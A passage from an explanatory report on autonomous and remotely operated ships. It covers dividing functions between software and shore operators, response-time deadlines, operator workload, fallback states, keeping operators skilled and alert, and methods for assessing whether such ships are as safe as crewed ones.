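A real table would be longer but still manageable. In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021) split a return voyage between two Norwegian ports into 20 legs and port operations, then merged similar ones into six general cases. They needed only eight separate allocations for three example functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation).

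They also give a formal check for gaps. Let *O* be all the conditions in the operational envelope, and let *M<sub>jk</sub>* be the conditions that allocation *k* of function *j* covers. Then for every function *j*,

⋃<sub>*k*</sub> *M<sub>jk</sub>* = *O*, and *M<sub>jk</sub>* ∩ *M<sub>jl</sub>* = ∅ whenever *k* ≠ *l*

The first condition means that somebody or something is responsible in all circumstances, and the second that two allocations never apply at once. Suppose software navigates when visibility is above two nautical miles and the operator does when it is below one. At a mile and a half, nobody is navigating. If the ranges overlapped instead, the software and the operator might steer against each other. The remote-operation chapter of the new code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, guards against overlap by allowing only one location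 to have control at a time. It also requires both the ship and the centre to show which location has control, and a transfer must never leave the ship without control.

The formal check finds gaps only in functions that somebody has listed. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives examples of functions that are easy to overlook. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot interpret another ship's sound signals or a radio call. Crews release the hook that secures the anchor chain and work the brake by hand, and they handle the heavy lines when a tug assists.

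Local knowledge is even harder to list. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe recalls a great-grandfather who captained a coastal steamer past the cliffs at Islandsberg, on the Swedish west coast, in the 1930s. The captain knew that in a westerly storm the waves cancelled each other out 40 to 50 metres from the rock, leaving a strip of smooth water. Printed sailing directions preserve only some knowledge of this kind.

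Removing the crew also creates new functions to assign. A technician may be working on the engine in port when an operator ashore tries to start it, so IMO wants a safeguard against remote starts during maintenance. Anyone the ship rescues from the water needs a way to talk to the remote operations centre.

IMO includes a summary of the finished allocation in the record that accompanies the ship's safety certificate, so an inspector can compare it with what the operators actually do.

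### Giving people whatever the machine cannot do

A quicker method is to automate everything possible and leave the rest to people. The Fitts list, a 1951 comparison of what people and machines do best, seems to support this method. It describes people as better at improvising and using judgement, and machines as better at repetitive work and fast, precise responses. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, find the list still remarkably relevant but warn against the jobs this kind of division can create.

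Bainbridge had already explained why an unprepared, out-of-practice operator struggles to take over. Frizell and Weir, who write about warships, add that automation tends to cut out suddenly, that there may be no established right answer, and that stepping in may be only a secondary duty. People are good at judgement, but they cannot use it well under those conditions.

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic at night. The automation handed control to the pilots, who could not make sense of their displays, and all 228 people aboard died. Porathe uses the accident to argue that software should keep following its own plan while it requests help, so that a person can overrule it without having to rescue the vehicle unprepared.

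A series of reasonable steps can also produce a bad job. Frizell and Weir describe a team in which separate operators control separate tasks with some help from automation. The company fully automates two of the tasks and has one person monitor both. It now needs one fewer operator, but the remaining job is to watch machines that usually work, which people do poorly.

The alternative is to design the human job as a whole. An operator who will have to handle the busy channel in an emergency might also steer the ship through it on some ordinary days, even though the software could manage alone. This takes staff time and brings back some risk of human error, so the developer has to weigh those drawbacks against the benefit of practice.

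Tasks left to the operator are less of a problem when there is plenty of time. An operator deciding whether to divert to another port for repairs can spend an hour reading and making phone calls first. Much of the danger comes from hard tasks with short deadlines, and the developer can calculate those deadlines.

### The time test

Rødseth and colleagues compare two times. The maximum response time, *T*<sub>MR</sub>, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, *T*<sub>DL</sub>, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the operation safe without help. A handover is safe only if

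*T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>

The comparison sets the slowest response against the earliest deadline, so good average performance is not enough.

For an obstacle ahead, the two sides are roughly

time available = detection range ÷ closing speed − time to manoeuvre

time needed = notice + find the right vehicle + understand + decide + act + signal delay

Suppose the coastal ship detects another vessel at 6,000 metres and needs three minutes to turn clear. An operator might take 30 seconds to notice the alarm, 30 seconds to find the right ship, three minutes to understand the situation, two minutes to decide and 55 seconds to enter a command. With five seconds of signal delay, the total is seven minutes. These operator times are illustrative.

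| Closing speed | Time until the ships meet | Time available to the operator | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 knots (8.2 m/s) | 12.1 minutes | 9.1 minutes | 7 minutes | Passes by 2.1 minutes |
| 30 knots (15.4 m/s) | 6.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 7 minutes | Fails by 3.5 minutes |

A car that can detect obstacles 50 metres ahead and is travelling at 25 metres per second would reach an obstacle two seconds after detecting it. Braking at 7.6 metres per second squared, the car needs 41 metres to stop, so braking would have to begin within 0.4 seconds. Nobody can take over that quickly, so the software has to avoid the obstacle itself.

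Rødseth's slides *Cars and MASS*, which compare the two kinds of vehicle, use nearly the same figures. A ship travelling at 30 km/h detects obstacles at 6,000 metres and has 12 minutes to react, while a car travelling at 100 km/h detects them at 50 metres and has two seconds. The slides label these times "crew reaction time", but they match the detection range divided by the vehicle's speed, so they fit a stationary obstacle and don't subtract the time needed for the manoeuvre. Two ships meeting head-on at 30 km/h each would have six minutes.

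Rødseth concludes that people can assist automation on ships, and the comparison supports this for slow encounters in open water. But the detection ranges are round numbers and vary with the object and the sensors. A car that sees 250 metres ahead has about eight seconds before it must brake. If the coastal ship's sensors detect a kayak only at 500 metres, the ship will reach it in about a minute, so its software has to avoid small boats without human help.

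The operator also has less time than the formula gives if the software first tries to solve the problem itself. If it spends four minutes on this, the operator has only 5.1 minutes left in the 16-knot encounter, which then fails the test. The test also applies only to problems that the software recognises.

The deadline must also leave time for the ship to enter its fallback state. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) sets the operator's deadline at the point when the automation must begin the fallback procedure. If stopping takes five minutes instead of the three needed for a turn, the 16-knot encounter leaves only nine seconds to spare.

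They calculate the deadline by tracing each sequence of states that could lead from normal running to a fallback, and adding up the shortest time the ship could spend in each state. If *p* is one such path and *t<sub>i</sub>* are the times along it,

*T*<sub>DL</sub> = min<sub>*p*</sub> Σ<sub>*i* in *p*</sub> *t<sub>i</sub>*

Suppose worsening traffic would take the ship through two states lasting at least four and three minutes, while an overheating motor would take it through two states of two minutes each. The deadline is four minutes, the shorter of the two totals. An operator who can always handle the traffic in time may still be too late for the motor.

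### How long operators take

Published response times for ship operators are mostly estimates. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest less than 10 seconds for an operator already overseeing the ship, less than 2 minutes for one busy with something else in the remote operations centre, and less than 10 minutes for someone elsewhere who may be asleep. A year later, Rødseth and colleagues put a sleeping crew's response at about 20 minutes. Both papers describe their values as rough or indicative, and Rødseth worked on both, so the twofold difference gives some idea of how imprecise the estimates are.

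The result can depend on the estimate of how long an operator in the centre needs. If the operator needs only two minutes, the 30-knot encounter passes the test by a minute and a half instead of failing it by three and a half.

Researchers have measured handovers much more thoroughly in cars. In Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in a non-emergency. UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane-keeping, gives drivers at least 10 seconds in a planned handover before the car starts to stop by itself. The slowest people in the experiment would have missed that deadline. But these times are a poor substitute for measurements in a remote operations centre, because a driver is already in the right vehicle and can take the wheel without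 fully understanding the situation.

The coastal ship's developer can make those measurements in a simulator. Operators should be working on other ships when the alarm comes, some of them late in a night shift, and timing should continue until their command reaches the ship. The number of trials matters because the result depends on the slow responses. With 59 independent trials, there is about a 95% chance that the slowest time is at least as long as the time within which 95% of responses would fall. With 20 trials, the chance is only 64%. Better displays could help operators understand the situation faster, but the developer should claim that improvement only after measuring it.

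### How many ships one operator can supervise

The measured time is valid only if the operator is free to respond. Under the concept developed in the European MUNIN project, each operator would monitor up to six ships in relaxed conditions. Fjørtoft and Rødseth report that six experienced nautical officers helped develop the concept, and that one aim was to learn how many ships a person could handle. The figure of six ships was therefore a design assumption, and a company cannot cite it as a tested limit.

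Suppose that each of six ships asks for help at random, on average once in ten hours, and that each request occupies the operator for 20 minutes. The operator's load is

6 × 20 ÷ 600 = 0.2

Even when an operator is busy only 20% of the time, roughly one request in five will arrive while the operator is handling another, and will have to wait.

In the 16-knot encounter, a request can wait only 2.1 minutes. With a load of 0.2 and one request every 100 minutes on average, the probability of a longer wait is

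1 − (1 − 0.2) × e<sup>0.01 × 2.1</sup> ≈ 0.18

Nearly every request that has to wait therefore misses the deadline. The six ships send about 14 requests a day, so if every request were this urgent, two or three ships a day would end up in a fallback state. Handling the most urgent request first would help if the operator can safely interrupt the current job.

A second operator would help more. With two people sharing the six ships, about 2% of requests would have to wait. If the company also doubled the fleet to twelve, keeping six ships per person, about 7% would have to wait, because one operator can respond while the other is busy. On this measure, a large centre is safer than several small ones with the same staffing ratio, but more ships depend on the same building and data links.

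These calculations assume that requests are independent, which is often untrue. Fog might trigger requests from all six ships within a few minutes. A single operator would reach the last ship after 100 minutes, and with two operators the last two ships would still wait 40 minutes. A faulty software update could have the same effect on ships in different waters. The San Francisco power cut caused a similar surge of requests from Waymo's cars.

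Staffing should therefore depend on the worst shared event the company intends to handle, not just on the average load. Supervisors can also spread the risk by assigning each operator ships in different areas. IMO requires each ship to have a minimum staffing document from the authorities, which must account for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal running. A centre that operates several ships also needs a combined watch plan, approved by every authority that issued one of those documents. These rules should help authorities detect when a company counts the same operator as fully available to each of six ships.

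### Choosing a fallback state

In the controller Rødseth and colleagues describe, the software keeps steering after requesting help and enters a fallback state only if the deadline passes. Porathe proposes showing the operator a countdown and the action the software will take when it ends. The operator can then agree, choose something else, or do nothing and know what will happen.

Not every fault calls for a fallback. IMO distinguishes fallback from a degraded state, in which one system is outside its limits but the ship as a whole is still within its operational envelope. Losing one of two radars on a clear day might count as degraded operation, while losing both in fog would require a fallback. Fallback procedures must be testable and specified in advance.

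MUNIN's original rule was that a ship should stop if it lost contact with the centre. Porathe argues that the right response depends on the surroundings. In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, the ship could continue for a while and wait for the link to return. In a crowded lane in the English Channel, it should check for overtaking traffic, leave the lane, hold position or anchor, and warn others by radio and signals. Rødseth adds that continuing is sometimes better for security, because jamming a data link is the easiest form of cyberattack and anyone with a jammer could halt a ship that always stopped when it lost the link.

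To choose a state for each situation, the developer needs to know which systems still work, how much room the ship has, how long it can safely stay there and whom it endangers in the meantime. For the coastal ship, the choices might be:

| Situation | Fallback state | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Data link lost on the open coast | Continue slowly to a waiting area | The software can still navigate safely |
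| Data link lost before a narrow channel | Hold position outside it | Enough battery power and sea room |
| Operator too late in a close encounter | Slow down or turn towards open water | The software has kept that option available |
| Propulsion lost near shore | Anchor and call a tug | Suitable depth and an anchor that works without a crew |
| Cargo fire | Go to a place where firefighters can board | Steering and propulsion unaffected by the fire |

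Each state also needs its own time limit and a way to leave it. Holding position uses power, and an anchor may start to drag when the wind rises. If a tug needs two hours to arrive, the ship must be able to stay safe for at least that long.

### When to shrink the operational envelope

Fallback states suit rare problems in places where the ship can wait safely. If the ship would need a fallback state on many ordinary voyages, or if no safe place is within reach, it is better to change the conditions in which it sails.

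The failed 30-knot encounter could happen regularly if the coastal ship sails at 16 knots and a ferry comes the other way at 14. With 6,000 metres of detection range and ten minutes needed in total, the highest closing speed that passes the test is 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots. The coastal ship would have to slow to about five knots whenever it might meet the ferry, which may be too slow to steer well in a strong wind.

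Another option is to have an operator watching before the ship enters the channel. That person has already found the ship and understood the traffic, so only the decision, the command and the signal delay remain. These take three minutes in the example, just under the 3.5 available. Frizell and Weir consider this kind of handover, at a known boundary and not in the middle of a crisis, workable for cars. But if six ships each make two half-hour passages a day, the planned watches alone raise one operator's load from 20% to 45%.

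If neither solution works, the developer should take the encounter out of the envelope, for example by scheduling the ship to pass when the ferry is not running. Rødseth and colleagues give daylight-only sailing and a maximum wave height of two metres as examples of such limits. The ship has to respond before it reaches a limit. If fog can form in 20 minutes and the nearest waiting area is 40 minutes away, the ship should not set out when the forecast makes fog likely.

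Designers also need to decide how to handle situations that the software may or may not be able to solve, because nobody can calculate a reliable deadline for them. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest either limiting how long the software may try before it alerts the operator or assigning the situation to the operator from the start. Either way, the ship has a known deadline in every condition, which they call constrained autonomy.

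Each restriction makes the ship less useful. Rødseth and colleagues propose that an owner could move a ship to a new route without repeating most of the approval, provided all the conditions there fall within the approved envelope. A ship approved only for daylight and light traffic would qualify for fewer routes, so its owner has a commercial reason to ask for a wider envelope than the measured response times support.

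## Keeping operators able to step in

An operator can have nine minutes to prevent a collision and still fail, because supervising a ship is poor preparation for taking control of it. Operators who move from the bridge to a control room lose the feel of the ship, an up-to-date picture of the traffic, regular practice and some alertness. They also find it harder to judge how far to trust the software. Experiments have measured some of the losses that Bainbridge predicted. Some results are better than her essay might suggest, and the findings help show which remedies are worthwhile.

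### What operators can no longer feel

Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025), in *A Motion for No Motion*, had 20 people drive the same Toyota Prius from the driver's seat, from a remote station on a platform that reproduced the car's movements, and from that station with the motion off. On a small closed track in Delft, the drivers followed a lane, passed an obstacle, stopped at a line and drove over bumps. The car could go no faster than 11 km/h when driven remotely.

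The remote drivers stayed in the lane about as well as they did from inside the car. But they stopped further from the line and kept further from the obstacle than they needed to. They also rated their awareness of the situation much lower, and their workload was at least 70% higher.

The moving platform did not measurably improve people's driving. They felt the road surface better with it, but they did not stop more accurately or find the work easier. The researchers think the camera's position made distances hard to judge. If so, a better view might help more than an expensive moving platform.

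Delay may explain part of the difference between driving aboard and driving remotely. Signals took roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds to make the round trip, during which a car travels 0.3 to 1.2 metres at 11 km/h and would travel 1.4 to 5.6 metres at 50 km/h. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) took part in the research, and its *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) notes that the value of motion at higher speeds is still unknown.

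It is also unknown whether feeling a ship's motion would help remote operators. An officer on board can feel the hull slamming into waves and slow down before anything breaks, while a flat test track produces no similar impacts. The coastal ship's developer could start by showing the hull's measured acceleration on a screen, then test whether a moving chair helps further.

Sound is easier to provide. The air traffic controllers who switched on airport sound at their remote tower evidently wanted it, but that doesn't show it improved their performance. Touch can also alert operators. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people wore a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was around either a car or a drone. They only had to observe and report, so the experiment cannot show whether such a vest helps anyone steer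 away from a hazard.

### Losing the picture and losing attention

Situation awareness means noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath cites an analysis that linked 71% of the human errors in ship accident reports to problems with situation awareness. Like the other human-error percentages, this figure depends on how investigators classify causes, but it suggests that crews on board already struggle to stay aware of their situation.

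The most relevant experiment on ships is by Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. In it, 32 people, some of them navigators and some video gamers, supervised simulated ships. After passively monitoring one or three ships for 5 or 30 minutes, each person dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the operator had to notice the problem and take over. Participants had 20 or 60 seconds to act, with or without a decision support system.

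Performance was worse with three ships, with less time and without decision support. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

That last result is encouraging, but half an hour is a small part of a watch. All participants went through the handover first, so they may have been expecting trouble by the second event. With only 32 people and five factors, the experiment also provides little evidence about combinations, such as a bored operator supervising three ships with 20 seconds to respond.

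Performance has declined more clearly in longer monitoring tasks. In an experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. A ship's display is more interesting than Mackworth's dial, so these percentages do not carry over directly, but they show why a test that lasts only a few minutes could make a design look better than it is.

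A button that operators must press regularly can detect someone who has collapsed or fallen fast asleep, but pressing it is weak evidence that an operator understands the traffic. Railways have long used such devices. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers can learn to respond so automatically that they keep doing it even when their awareness has declined.

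### Fading skills and misplaced trust

Lack of practice affects some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

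If the same is true of ship operators, an hour of practice would be better spent on working out where the traffic is going and noticing when a sensor is wrong than on steering. But Casner and colleagues tested pilots who still flew regularly, and a remote operator may go months without controlling a ship.

People trust a machine appropriately when they rely on it where it works and check it where it may fail. The more reliable the machine, the harder this is to learn from experience. If the coastal ship's software misjudges one encounter in 1,000 and an operator sees 20 encounters per shift, the software will make one error every 50 shifts on average. Between errors, the operator's checks will find nothing wrong, which makes checking seem unnecessary.

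In the test-track study *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues ran three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable but imperfect automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Despite these reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object.

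These drivers saw the obstacle, so a camera that tracks gaze would have rated them attentive. Their mistake was expecting the car to avoid it. An operator ashore could likewise see a kayak on the video feed and assume the ship had detected it too.

Operators can also trust a system too little. If they override good decisions or ignore warnings after too many false alarms, the ship loses the benefit of the automation. Operators therefore need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones, which an instruction to be careful does not give them.

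### Displays of the machine's intentions and limits

A display can show the four kinds of information that van de Merwe (2023) distinguishes for collision avoidance: the objects the system has detected, its assessment of the risk, its planned actions and how it is carrying them out. Showing the detected objects could help with the kayak, because if the operator can see it on camera but the display doesn't mark it, the software has probably missed it.

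Research on such displays, which specialists call automation transparency, is fairly encouraging. Van de Merwe co-wrote a review that found a "promising effect" on performance, without added mental workload, when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals. For his doctoral research, described in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he reviewed 17 articles, watched and interviewed 11 navigators, and developed displays in workshops with five.

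In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system. Operators need to be able to interpret a display when asked, but they also have to notice, after a dull hour, that it needs another look.

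Another approach is to explain why the system chose one manoeuvre over another. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants imagined themselves as supervisors and accepted or declined proposed manoeuvres in four encounters, two of them with several vessels. The study did not test how well or how quickly people could react. The explanations might help an operator who has several minutes, but reading them takes some of that time.

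Extra information does not always correct misplaced trust. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) gave people a highly reliable but imperfect aid for avoiding ship collisions. They sometimes added a confidence score that reflected the difficulty of the situation, hoping that people would follow the advice more selectively, but the results were disappointing. Developers should not assume that showing a percentage next to each recommendation will make operators check the doubtful ones.

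### Porathe's two proposals

Porathe proposes a display that opens automatically with an alarm and helps an operator who has been busy with another ship catch up. It would summarise the situation for decisions over the next one to ten minutes, show the software's assessment of the problem and its planned solution, and provide simple controls for overriding the software. He thinks the software should make any split-second decisions.

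In his sketch for a small passenger ferry, a solid green line marks the route the software chose, with a certainty score beside it. Dashed green lines mark other routes that obey the collision rules, while yellow and red lines mark routes that break them. An operator who disagrees with the software clicks a different line.

The display would save the time an operator now spends finding the right ship and gathering information from several screens. But Porathe acknowledges that it depends on the software's own diagnosis. If the software fails to detect a problem, the display never opens, and if it misdiagnoses the problem, the operator loses time reading irrelevant information. The control room therefore still needs an independent view from the cameras and radar.

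His other proposal, for short losses of contact, is to run a copy of the ship's decision software ashore on the same data. If the link failed, the copy would continue to simulate what the ship was probably doing, perhaps with position reports relayed by other vessels. The simulation would soon go out of date, so it should look obviously different from live data and show how long ago contact was lost.

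Porathe wrote during the pandemic and did not consult any users, so these remain design ideas. The closest evidence in their favour comes from Veitch and colleagues' 2024 experiment, in which people did worse without decision support, but that was a different tool. A fair test would compare how long operators take to choose a safe action with Porathe's display and with ordinary screens, including cases where the software's diagnosis is wrong.

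### Warning people earlier without wearing them out

The same experiment also supports early warnings, since people performed worse with 20 seconds than with 60. Some hazards may need more notice than others. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers taking over from automation, found that the type of hazard influenced their behavior most. It recommends earlier or more urgent alerts for moving pedestrians. The coastal ship might warn earlier about a kayak that could change direction than about a ferry on a fixed route.

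However, earlier warnings are less certain. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 encounters will become dangerous. An early warning catches all 50 but also goes off in 5% of the harmless ones, which adds about 500 false warnings, so only one warning in 11 is real. A later warning with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% is right half the time, but it leaves the operator less time to respond.

People stop responding to alarms that are usually unimportant. *When technology takes the night watch*, an article from the Norwegian industry group Ocean Autonomy Cluster, describes a ship where an alarm sounded every five minutes. Each time, the first officer had to leave the lookout position and walk to the back of the bridge to silence it. Eventually he stopped checking what the alarms were for.

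The coastal ship can avoid much of this problem by alerting operators in two stages. An early notice might change a vessel's colour on the chart and add a line to a list, without making a sound or requiring an answer. The loud alarm would follow only if the operator had to decide something. This works only if operators look at the quiet notices, so the developer should measure how often they do.

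### Active tasks in quiet periods

*When Context Dominates* also reports that questionnaires, skin measurements and brain measurements all suggested that passive monitoring takes effort, even when a person has nothing else to do. The paper suggests that giving people a controlled task during automated driving might make them more consistently ready to take over, but this is an inference from the measurements and still needs a direct test.

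Conversation is one possible way to keep operators able to step in. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) studied people in a real automated car with a conversational agent based on a language model. The car drove seven monotonous laps of about three minutes each and asked the person to take over on the last one. This request was mainly meant to give context for the interview afterwards, so the study is better evidence of what people thought of the agent than of whether it made them safer.

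A task about the traffic seems more promising than talking, which may keep operators awake without keeping their attention on the ship. Every 20 minutes or so, an operator could predict where the nearest ferry will be in five minutes, and the system could later show where it actually was. This would update the operator's understanding of the traffic, and a run of poor predictions would alert the supervisor to a problem that pressing a button would not reveal. The task would have to stop immediately when a real alarm came in.

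### Practice on the real ship and in a simulator

Scheduled manual operation could plausibly prevent skill loss, but no experiment seems to have tested how much of it a remote ship operator needs. A project presented in the 2025 Autonomous Ship Conference session *Augmenting human capabilities in the era of autonomous shipping* plans to study skill loss and simulator training for unexpected failures.

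Until there are results, operators could practice steering the coastal ship through the channel in good weather, sometimes without the software's suggested route, to exercise the skills that the pilots in Casner's study had trouble with. The software should still be able to stop a dangerous turn. But good weather gives no practice with rare failures, and disabling the engine near rocks for training would be too dangerous.

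A simulator can provide that practice safely. Suppose ships of this type lose propulsion near shore once in 2,000 voyages. Five operators take turns at a desk that supervises six of these ships around the clock. Each ship makes 500 voyages a year, so the desk covers 3,000. Each operator would face the failure about once every three years and four months. With a simulator exercise every three months, they would practise it about 13 times for each real occurrence.

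The exercises also need to be unpredictable. For *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots in a simulator. One group practised problems in a varied and unpredictable way, while the other knew more about what was coming. In a later surprise test, the first group was better at applying what it had learned. Yearly exercises are therefore likely to teach less if operators know in advance which failure will occur and when.

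Some governments and maritime organisations wanted the IMO code to be specific about training. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) contains a draft by Germany and others, which is not the text that IMO adopted. Under this draft, remote operators on watch would need at least the qualifications of seafarers aboard, plus training in remote operation that ended with a demonstration of competence. Drills required on the ship would also have to include the remote operations centre.

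### Designing the control room with its users

ISO 9241-210, an international standard for human-centred design, provides a process for choosing among these measures. Designers study the context in which people will use the system, specify what users need, produce a design and evaluate it. They then return to any earlier step that the evaluation shows was inadequate. Veitch and colleagues followed this process for the Shore Control Lab in Norway.

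1. **Understand the context of use.** The designers describe the users, their abilities, their tasks and their surroundings. The Norwegian team interviewed and observed controllers at the remote air-traffic tower in Bodø, and watched the "safety host" of an autonomous city bus during normal driving and manual takeovers. The workshop with six academics identified who else had a stake in the control centre. The team then divided the operator's work into planning a voyage, monitoring it, intervening and reviewing it afterwards.
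2. **Specify the users' requirements.** From that workshop and the larger one with thirteen participants, the team drew up technical, physical, organisational and cultural needs. It avoided describing operators as captains or masters, because the old ranks might have brought assumptions about the job with them.
3. **Produce a design.** The first prototype was a 1:20 model of fibreboard, cardboard and foam on a printed floor plan. Moving pieces around was a cheap way to discuss space, lighting and cables. A more detailed model followed, and then the full-size room with a simulator.
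4. **Evaluate it.** Participants in the larger workshop commented on the first model, and the team used their feedback in the next versions.

The evaluation consisted of discussion and included no timed hazards or takeovers and no long watch. The team expected its one-ship design to scale to several ships but did not test this.

Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a later workstation from the lab, called Prometheus, that took seven design cycles. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), also from the lab, reports a sea trial in which five people overrode a real autonomous vessel. They imagined being responsible for ten ferries and thought aloud while using the controls. Such a trial is good for revealing confusing controls, but five internally chosen participants are too few to establish how often operators succeed.

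Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, argue that human-centred standards are unsuited to emergencies that neither engineers nor operators have anticipated, because nobody can specify what the user will need. They want engineers to work more closely with the people who run the ships, and researchers to use flexible scenarios instead of tightly scripted ones.

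A process based on known tasks cannot guarantee a good design for unknown ones. But an operator in an unforeseen emergency still needs readable screens and a current picture of the traffic, and designers can get even these wrong. *When technology takes the night watch* mentions a brand-new ferry whose screens were so bright at night that the crew covered them with paper. Testing a prototype in the dark with a navigator for one evening would probably have exposed the problem.

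### Writing a requirement that a design can fail

A requirement that the display be "intuitive" is useless for testing, because designers can claim that any display meets it. The same article suggests a measurable alternative: 95% of qualified navigators should be able to activate a given function within 30 seconds, after one hour of training. This is a good requirement for a control, but it doesn't test whether the navigator knows which function to use.

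For the coastal ship, a more demanding requirement might be that 95% of trained operators identify the hazard and choose a safe action within the time available, after two uneventful hours. The developer has to define each part before the test:

| Part of the requirement | What the developer might specify |
|---|---|
| Trained operators | People with the qualifications and training of the future staff, including some on night shifts |
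| Identify the hazard | Point out the vessel or fault and say what will happen if nobody acts |
| Choose a safe action | Enter a command from a list that independent navigators approved beforehand |
| Time available | The deadline calculated for that encounter, including signal delay |
| Two uneventful hours | Normal supervision of the planned number of ships, with no hint of when an event will come |

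The hazards should include some that the software reports and some that it misses. The developer should present the two results separately, because a high score on reported hazards could hide a poor one on missed hazards.

Test results can also depend on who takes part. The 18 people who tested remote driving displays in *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) had an average age under 24, and only five said they had relevant experience. Such volunteers are suitable for comparing two displays, but their success rate may differ from that of a 50-year-old former ship's officer.

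Twenty operators would be too few for this test too. To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 95%, the developer could use any of these plans:

| Operators tested | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true success rate is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The smallest test is cheap but would reject a very good design almost half the time. The largest would take more than 248 hours of simulator time, since each trial starts with two quiet hours. Testing a few people repeatedly would save on recruitment, but their results would not be independent, and after the first surprise they would expect another. A small company may have to accept a lower confidence level and keep someone aboard the ship while it collects more evidence.

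The 95% figure has to come from the safety argument. In the earlier example, the new system had to avert 85% of the accidents that crews now avert. Suppose the software recognises 95% of those situations and asks for help, and operators deal with 95% of the requests in time. Together they avert about 90%, which is enough even if nobody catches the rest. If the operators' success rate after two quiet hours is only 85%, the total falls to about 81%, which is below the requirement, so the developer has to improve the display, shorten the watch or give the operator fewer ships.

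## Assessing equivalence before the system operates

A maritime authority has to approve the coastal ship before anyone knows how often it will have accidents. The developer can offer simulations and sea trials, but a few months of trials cannot establish an accident rate. If crewed ships have 10 accidents per 10,000 voyages, one ship making 500 voyages a year would have an accident about every two years. The comparison with conventional operation therefore rests mainly on analysis of what could go wrong, what would keep it from becoming an accident, and whether a crew would cope better.

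### Hazard workshops and fault trees

Assessments usually start with experts meeting to list hazards. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, 2020) summarises SAFEMASS, a project DNV carried out for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). In one part of the project, industry experts spent two days discussing three identical uncrewed ships supervised from shore by one bridge operator and one engine operator. The analysts then used the list of hazards to build a fault tree for a collision.

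A fault tree starts with the accident and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the coastal ship's radio link drops on one channel passage in 50, and the software needs an operator's help on one passage in 100. If the two are independent, both will happen on one passage in 5,000, leaving the ship without the help it needs.

A major concern in SAFEMASS was that an operator watching three ships might miss an object that the software had also missed. Even when the software raises an alarm, the operator depends largely on the same sensor data. The operator can help only if the displays present that data in a form a person can interpret when the software cannot.

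The project also recommended that a critical event on one ship should automatically put the others into a fallback state. This would free the operators to deal with the emergency, but it would also stop the unaffected ships wherever they were. A fault tree for a single ship would not reveal that danger.

### Describing the ship and its failures

EMSA then commissioned DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), a method with its own software for judging whether automation and remote operation are at least as safe as conventional shipping. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version in 19 steps. The method could be applied, for example, to the coastal ship losing its radio link in a narrow channel, where the operator decides how to avoid other vessels under the draft allocation.

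Analysts work mainly from the concept of operations, a document that describes the route, the staffing and the division of work. They divide the ship's mission into phases, such as arrival in port, and operations, such as docking. They then pick the relevant functions from a generic function tree, in which broad goals such as navigation branch into smaller tasks. They continue down the tree until a single person or computer is responsible for each action. For the radio link, the computer that manages the ship's radios is responsible for carrying data and commands between ship and shore. The analysts also note what else this action needs, such as antennas, electrical power and a mobile network.

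Next, the analysts go through eight types of failure for each function. "Not provided" means a dead link, "too late" could mean that the operator sees an old picture, and "not followed" could mean that the ship rejects a corrupted command. Each failure can have six types of cause, from a broken part to deliberate jamming. That makes 48 combinations per function, so the analysts merge those with the same consequences and safeguards.

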